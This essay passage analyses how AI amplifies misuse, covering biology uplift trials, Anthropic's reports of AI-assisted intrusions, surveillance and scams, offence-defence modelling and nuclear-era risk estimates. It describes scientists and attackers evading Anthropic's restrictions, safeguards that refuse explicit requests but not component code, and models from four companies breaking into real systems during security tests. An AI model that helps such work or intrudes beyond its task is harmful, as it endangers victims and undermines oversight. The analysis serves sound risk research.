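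The rate of misuse might also change. Hardly anyone gains from destroying a city, but many people would like to rule a country, so concentrated power tempts people with ordinary ambitions. Amodei thinks we should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to seize or hold power than about attacks by individuals. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, whereas AI might not. Nielsen is uneasy about power passing to those who build and control technology, a group that includes Amodei. The few people who hold power can also make honest mistakes, and when a gatekeeper sets a safeguard badly, the error affects every user at once.

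Dividing control can reduce the danger. Suppose five people hold keys to a powerful system, and each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse it. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of abuse is 41 percent. If three must agree, it falls below 1 percent. This calculation assumes the five are independent, but if one government or company appoints them all, they may share the same loyalties and blind spots.

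The case for restricting access depends largely on how much harm a single misuse can do. If the worst case is dozens of deaths, the police and courts can deal with the few offenders, and wide access lets ordinary people defend themselves and keep watch on the powerful. If the worst case is millions of deaths, the case for restriction is much stronger, even with imperfect gatekeepers. Anthropic's approach reflects this distinction, since it withholds dangerous skills in two fields and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone. The US government also has a say over access. Its directives had already led Anthropic to pull earlier versions of both models, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

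## AI assistance to biological attack: what the trials show

Restricting a model's biology skills prevents harm only if those skills would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. To measure this uplift, researchers compare people who use AI with similar people who have only the internet. Without the comparison group, a novice's success with a chatbot is weak evidence of uplift, because a search engine might have worked just as well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the AI by itself, to find out whether the person adds anything.

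Uplift here is the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. If 2 percent of people succeed without AI and 6 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 3. A rise from two in a million to six in a million is also an uplift of 3, so the starting rate matters too.

Results also depend on the kind of task. Exam questions are independent, so a few wrong answers lower the score only slightly, whereas one wrong step can ruin a whole plan. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong and find out why. Testing with real weapons would be unethical, so researchers use safe substitutes, which may be easier or harder than the real thing.

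### Questions on a screen

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets. Some had the leading language models of mid-2025, and others had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without the models and over 17 percent with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

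On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 28 percent, novices without them scored 5 percent, and experts without AI scored 22 percent. However, only ten of the novices took the written tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent and the novices using them scored 25 percent. The models gave no advantage on a long virology task for which every novice received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper had already removed the need to search for information. Almost 90 percent of the novices with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

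### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless substitute. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

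The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) did so. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the group with models about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Other measures suggested that the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent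 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's organisers wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

The trial's result is some reason for reassurance, but so few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of what a trial should be able to detect. By Active Site's estimates, an effect that large is very unlikely for novices using 2025 models.

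The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so real attackers would face more obstacles than the participants did. But real attackers might also use AI better. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

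A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found weak evidence of uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four. In preparatory sessions, another version of ChatGPT had often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

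### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the Active Site trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They studied the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method of joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so the models should have been able to help.

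By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them made the right product, so the success rate in the practical work was as high as 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. That count implied a success rate about half as high, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

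Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to wrong advice. They found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and were worse at handling badly written questions.

A reanalysis can show where people failed and whether a newer model answers the same questions correctly, but not what those people would have done with the right answers. Another 31 people requested materials but got the wrong pieces or method. If they had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as those who did, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. But the people who chose correctly may have been more careful workers, in which case the number would be lower. Testing new models on the old models' mistakes also favours the new ones, which may make different mistakes elsewhere. Only another trial could establish how much more current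 models help than the internet does.

### How much protection hands-on skill gives

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider skill, more than knowledge, the main barrier for many untrained people. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and that these are common. In 2022, US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science.

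The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only five of its 76 members completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory. The number of graduates is good evidence that many people have laboratory skills, but weaker evidence that an untrained person could learn them quickly alone.

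RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* warns that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can overcome such a barrier, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Working with viruses may also demand different skills.

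The RAND researchers also reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. Novices in the Active Site trial, however, often got wrong advice from newer models. The difference may be partly due to who was asking, since experts ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer.

### Novices and trained people

For the same reason, AI may be more dangerous when trained people use it than when novices do. Trained people already have the manual skills, so good advice might be all they lack. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to novices is probably the wrong measure for the largest risks.

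An invented example shows how a smaller uplift to a smaller group can matter more.

| Group | Attempts | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Trained people | 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |

AI triples novices' chances of success and only doubles trained people's, but trained people account for most of the added successes. With a hundred times as many novices, novices would account for most of them. Trained people may also be less willing to attack, as Amodei suggests.

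No published trial seems to have tested AI assistance to trained biologists in a laboratory. The evidence about trained biologists comes mostly from AI developers and concerns planning. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory plans in virology. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37.

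None of the plans was complete, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the documentation. Participants who used Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. In the other trial, which involved planning a biological catastrophe, the assessors judged no plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. AI can evidently raise an expert's score by more than two-thirds without making the plan workable.

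Anthropic has since become more worried. In June the company judged that its newer Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August it believed Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

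These judgements are compatible with the Active Site result because they concern models about a year newer, but they rest on less rigorous evidence than a randomised laboratory trial. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the rare experts. It objected that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten specialists and had not asked outsiders to check its conclusion.

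### Five cases of real use

Trials cannot show who would seek such help outside a study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models. The company banned their accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm. All the research could also have had peaceful uses, such as developing treatments.

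The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given only limited, mainly clerical help, because safeguards had restricted the researcher to its weaker models. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. None of the cases had a comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the scientists would have achieved without Claude.

Specialists disagreed about whether the cases showed state involvement. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases did not establish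 any link to a state weapons programme.

Koblentz pointed out that armed forces also study diseases to protect their own troops, and that the pathogens in the report already threaten public health. The scientists' secrecy might indicate a weapons programme, but they might simply have wanted the best available tools. To decide which, he would look at their publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence that their country has a weapons programme.

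Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot easily make those checks. Koblentz's reading is the safer one given the public evidence. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

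### What this implies for the malice formula

The trials bear most directly on one of the four factors in the malice formula, the chance of success. They make it unlikely that the models of 2025 greatly increase that chance for novices, but a modest increase is possible. Even modest help could matter if it applied to every step. Raising the success rate at each of ten steps from 90 to 95 percent would raise the chance of completing all ten from 35 to 60 percent. Current models probably help more, but nobody has measured how much they help in a laboratory.

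AI lets many more people answer questions that once required an expert. There is much less evidence that it has increased the number who can do the practical work. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5.1, more people with basic technical training could become able to do that work, depending on who gets access to such models without safeguards.

The share of people who would attempt a biological attack is almost unknown. The trial participants were doing harmless work for a study, so their behaviour is not evidence of how willing anyone is to attack. The five cases show that some scientists doing sensitive work want AI badly enough to break the rules, but not that they want to hurt anyone.

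AI would make each successful attack deadlier if it helped skilled teams develop a worse weapon, but not if it only helped more people make a known one. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 falls short of giving skilled teams that help, but the company admits some uncertainty.

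## AI in cyberattack and cyberdefence

Criminals, spies and activists already use AI to break into computers, so cyberattack is the field where outsiders can best observe AI amplifying malice. Evidence about AI and biological attack, by contrast, comes mostly from trials with harmless substitutes. The evidence on cyberattacks is still incomplete, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

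Anthropic's September report, the source of the five biological cases, also describes cyberattacks and surveillance that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth: roughly, how fast attackers work, how many victims they reach and how far they get into each victim's systems. Like the biological cases, these cases had no comparison group, so they do not show precisely how much AI added.

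### Theft, exposure and surveillance

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses. They used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. These tokens can let an intruder into an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

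There were so many victims partly because 200 organisations relied on one supplier, and relying on a shared model creates the same weakness. AI probably helped mainly by making it practical to search so many unfamiliar systems so quickly.

In another case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and built a search engine on the dark web that let visitors search by name for people linked to a political movement. Political opinions published this way cannot be made secret again.

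Governments also use AI to surveil people. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to bypass this requirement. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting journalists and opposition members.

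On autocracy, Amodei worried that AI might do work that people would refuse to do. In this case, one willing engineer used an AI subscription to do work that would normally take a team. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not stop the system because it runs on local computers with other AI models.

Safeguards stop openly harmful requests better than they stop the work that makes harm possible. When two Iranian surveillance units used Claude, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but did not refuse many of their requests to build software. Much of the code in a surveillance system resembles code in an ordinary business database, so a request for one part of it may look innocent.

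### The limits of a company's own caseload

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it says they "aren't typical misuse". An earlier Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts was also selective. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the study included only accounts the company knew enough about to assess the attackers' methods.

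Such a selection can greatly overstate the average harm per offender. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 990 achieve nothing and ten steal from 20 companies each. A report on only those ten would show an average of 20 victims per offender, while the average across all 1,000 is 0.2. The selection can also understate harm, because Anthropic cannot count attackers it failed to notice or those who used another company's model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and its monitoring works.

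The report is more useful as evidence of what is possible and who is doing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations in September 2025 and got into a handful of them. Within a year, the company had found criminals and lone activists working in a similar way. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days in a failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

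These cases support the claim that AI enables more people to carry out complex attacks. They are weaker evidence that attacks become more harmful as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and that a human directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

### When a small target becomes worth attacking

A criminal who wants money will attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, mostly in skilled labour, and the attacker can expect to gain $2,000 from a small firm. The firm is safe because the attacker would lose $8,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same attack makes a profit of $1,900, even though the firm's security and the criminal's motives have not changed.

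Lower attack costs can matter a great deal because there are so many small targets. Suppose a country has 10 large firms worth $1 million each to an attacker, 1,000 medium-sized firms worth $20,000 each and 100,000 small firms worth $2,000 each. If attacking a firm costs $10,000, criminals have 1,010 worthwhile targets, worth $30 million in total. If it costs $100, they have 101,010, worth $230 million.

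Anthropic draws the same conclusion from its cases, arguing that AI has cut the cost of attacking while leaving the possible gains largely unchanged, so targets that were once marginal are now worth the effort. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) extends the point to scams. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. With thousands of automated personas, scammers don't have to write every message themselves, so they can try almost anyone instead of choosing victims carefully.

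However, AI does not remove all of an attacker's costs. Criminals still risk prison, and they need time to negotiate ransoms, launder money and find buyers for stolen data. If these costs come to $3,000 per victim, the small firm is still safe. The calculation matters less to spies and activists, who want information or publicity. Cheaper labour mainly lets them do more with the same budget.

The small firm can also protect itself by making attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose the expected gain of $2,000 came from a 10 percent chance of stealing $20,000. When an attack cost $10,000, the firm needed no special protection. When it costs $100, the firm must cut the chance of success below 0.5 percent to make an attack unprofitable. Firms that were once too small to be worth attacking now need good security.

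### Volume uplift

Cheaper attacks should lead to more attempts. Murray and colleagues call this increase *volume uplift* and define it as

volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts by each) / (attackers without AI × attempts by each)

where the attempts are those made in a year. If 100 attackers make 20 attempts each without AI, and 150 attackers make 60 attempts each with it, volume uplift is 9,000 / 2,000, or 4.5. The number of victims need not rise as much. If the success rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent because the newcomers are careless, successful attacks increase from 40 to 90, which is a factor of only 2.25.

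The inputs for attacks without AI come from past incidents, published statistics and expert judgement, while those for attacks with AI are all estimates. The nine human experts covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

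Murray and colleagues also compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts are therefore least reliable for results like volume uplift, which is made up entirely of quantities. If they also underestimated quantities in the other scenarios, the true volume uplift there is larger than the models' estimates.

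AI increased the estimated volume of attacks most for simple phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, and for data theft. The estimated volume of top-level espionage fell, probably because the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 would hinder highly skilled spies. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the estimated number of attackers targeting small businesses but hardly changed the number targeting large ones, which fits the break-even argument. The infrastructure scenarios fit it less well because the estimated number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones.

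More activity can also achieve very little. Anthropic's report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible interest from real readers.

### The record of late 2026

Estimates of global losses from cybercrime are too uncertain to show whether AI has made it worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10 percent rise would add $50 billion a year but would be too small to detect given that range. The estimate also includes spending on defence, so the total could rise because companies were buying better protection.

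In September 2026, software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen the number of flaws attackers exploit rise in line with the number being discovered.

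Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Yet none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks disabled services and others gave intruders access they could use later.

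The November statements are compatible because AI-assisted attacks can increase as existing attackers adopt AI, even if the total number of attacks changes little. The phrase "a marked rise" also leaves the size of the increase unspecified.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not show how many. A single breach at a shared supplier can also produce many reports, as the theft from 200 customers illustrates.

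According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A successful attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water services, could endanger lives. But the warning was about targeting, which is weaker evidence of harm than a count of successful attacks would be.

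The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Much of the harm therefore depends on defenders' mistakes as well as attackers' malice. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find.

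If attempted intrusions increase quickly enough, losses will rise despite good security practice. An organisation that stops 99 percent of 100 attempts a year suffers one intrusion. If it faces 1,000 attempts and still stops 99 percent, it suffers ten. To get back to one intrusion a year, it would have to stop 99.9 percent.

Attackers may also soon have better tools. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

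Such skills can do damage without any malice, and tests meant to measure the danger have created it on a small scale. Martin reported in September that models from four leading AI companies had got into real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

### How more investment can favour either side

AI also helps defenders find flaws. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can shift even when both sides increase investment equally. When investment is low, defenders leave many gaps, and extra effort on both sides mostly helps attackers find them. As investment grows, defenders eventually cover nearly every gap, and attackers gain little from looking harder.

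Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and defenders have not fixed it. The table shows how many flaws attackers could use, on average, depending on how many of the flaws found by defenders are fixed in time.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 4% |
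|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 87 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 95 |

In this model, if defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers at first and then help defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted. The turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws. But if defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

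The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they used the same AI model, they might find mostly the same flaws, which would help defenders who made their repairs first. Defenders can also get a head start if a developer gives them a new model before releasing it to the public. Similarity between AI models is a danger, however, when people rely on one model to check another, because both may make the same errors.

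The model also leaves out new flaws. Programmers keep adding code, and AI helps them write it faster. If they add flaws faster than anyone removes them, the balance might never turn in defenders' favour.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

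A steady share of exploited flaws is not evidence that defenders are winning, because the number exploited still rises with the total. At 1.4 percent, 1,400 of every 100,000 flaws are exploited. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. The number of victims may not have doubled, because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

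Some defenders are fixing software flaws in large numbers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, according to Horne.

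Other projects have not kept up. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. They may have made some fixes that nobody had marked yet, and recent reports will take time to address. But if the true figure stayed near 4 percent, the last column of the table would apply, and better tools would mostly help attackers.

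Microsoft can assign many engineers to fix security flaws, but volunteers maintain a lot of free software. An AI system can send one of these volunteers a hundred reports of flaws in an afternoon, and the volunteer must then check each one and make sure that the fix doesn't break anything. Once a fix is ready, it protects only the users who install it.

Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a hospital's computers may move on to another target, but the hospital's own security team cannot risk a crash. CrowdStrike's faulty update shows the damage a defender can do by making a mistake at high speed. A gradual release would have limited that damage, but pressure to install fixes within hours leaves less time for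 one.

Defenders can do more than repair software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of measure that reduce harm even if dangerous AI is already widely available. Avoidance, such as international agreements to prosecute attackers, makes attacks harder or riskier to attempt. Defence, such as staff training, makes attempts less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage when an attack succeeds. For example, a power company can keep a spare system ready in case it loses its main one.

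These measures act on different factors in the malice formula, so modest improvements multiply. Cutting attempts, the success rate and the harm per success by 30 percent each would reduce expected harm by about two-thirds. If AI also increased the volume of attacks 4.5-fold and nothing else changed, expected harm would still be about 50 percent higher than before. Remedy would be especially useful against attackers whom no law can deter, but it would do little for people whose political opinions are already public.

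### Signs that defence is gaining

Reported breaches are a better measure of whether defence is failing than attempted attacks or known flaws. Attempts can increase because AI makes them easier, and finding flaws is the first step in repairing them. However, reported breaches can also rise because organisations detect more intrusions or because the law requires them to report more.

A fall in the number of exploited flaws would be stronger evidence. If recorded flaws doubled again to 200,000, the share exploited would have to drop below 0.7 percent for the number exploited to fall below 1,400. Defenders would also need to fix flaws faster than AI finds them. If Anthropic added 400 flaws a month to its ledger and maintainers repaired 500, they would clear the 4,866 outstanding in about four years, but at 300 repairs a month the backlog would keep growing.

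Security also depends on whether organisations install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. If most organisations install a fix within ten days and attackers need thirty, most are protected. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the defenders' to five, most organisations are exposed even though they install fixes faster.

The most direct test of whether good security practice is keeping pace with AI-assisted attackers would compare intrusions at organisations that follow it with intrusions at similar ones that don't. Suppose attempts rise tenfold, but intrusions at firms that install fixes within a day stay at two per thousand firms a year, while intrusions at similar firms that take a month rise from 10 to 60 per thousand. Good practice would then be keeping pace, and the main task would be to help the slower firms adopt it.

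## The comparison with nuclear weapons

A firm that installs security fixes too late can usually recover from a break-in and do better next time, but nobody can plan to learn from a nuclear war that way. For this reason, people who fear the worst from AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. Their critics reply that the two have little in common. The nuclear record is worth studying either way, because it covers eighty years of attempts to avoid mistakes at very high stakes.

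### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into carbon and oxygen and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction and the heat sustained it, the reaction might burn through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

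Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had studied the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then worked the problem out in detail. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous value they could defend. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. Above 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that point.

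Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, and the government kept it classified until 1973. Bethe insisted the physicists had settled the question before the test. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Enrico Fermi nevertheless took joking bets hours before the test on whether the explosion would destroy the world. General Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

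### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's later rebuttal that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

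Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' report from which anyone could have derived such a figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, although her article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Kent infers from this that Compton probably did say it.

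If so, the figure is worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it shows roughly what risk one senior official thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Later retellings have misreported the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

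In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced system. The precedent is weaker than the name suggests, because Compton probably did not calculate his number. The Manhattan Project physicists also knew which two rates to compare and had equations for both, but nobody has comparable equations for what a large trained network will do in a new situation.

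### The calculation that was wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. They had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute, but according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* it made up just 40 percent of the lithium. The rest was lithium-7. Fast neutrons from the explosion split its nuclei and produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel.

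Bostrom notes that the same community of scientists calculated both the yield of the Castle Bravo test and whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that we are lucky the mistake was in the yield. He calls the alternative "Castle Bravissimo", a history in which the atmosphere could burn, the reason was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, and life on Earth ended in 1945.

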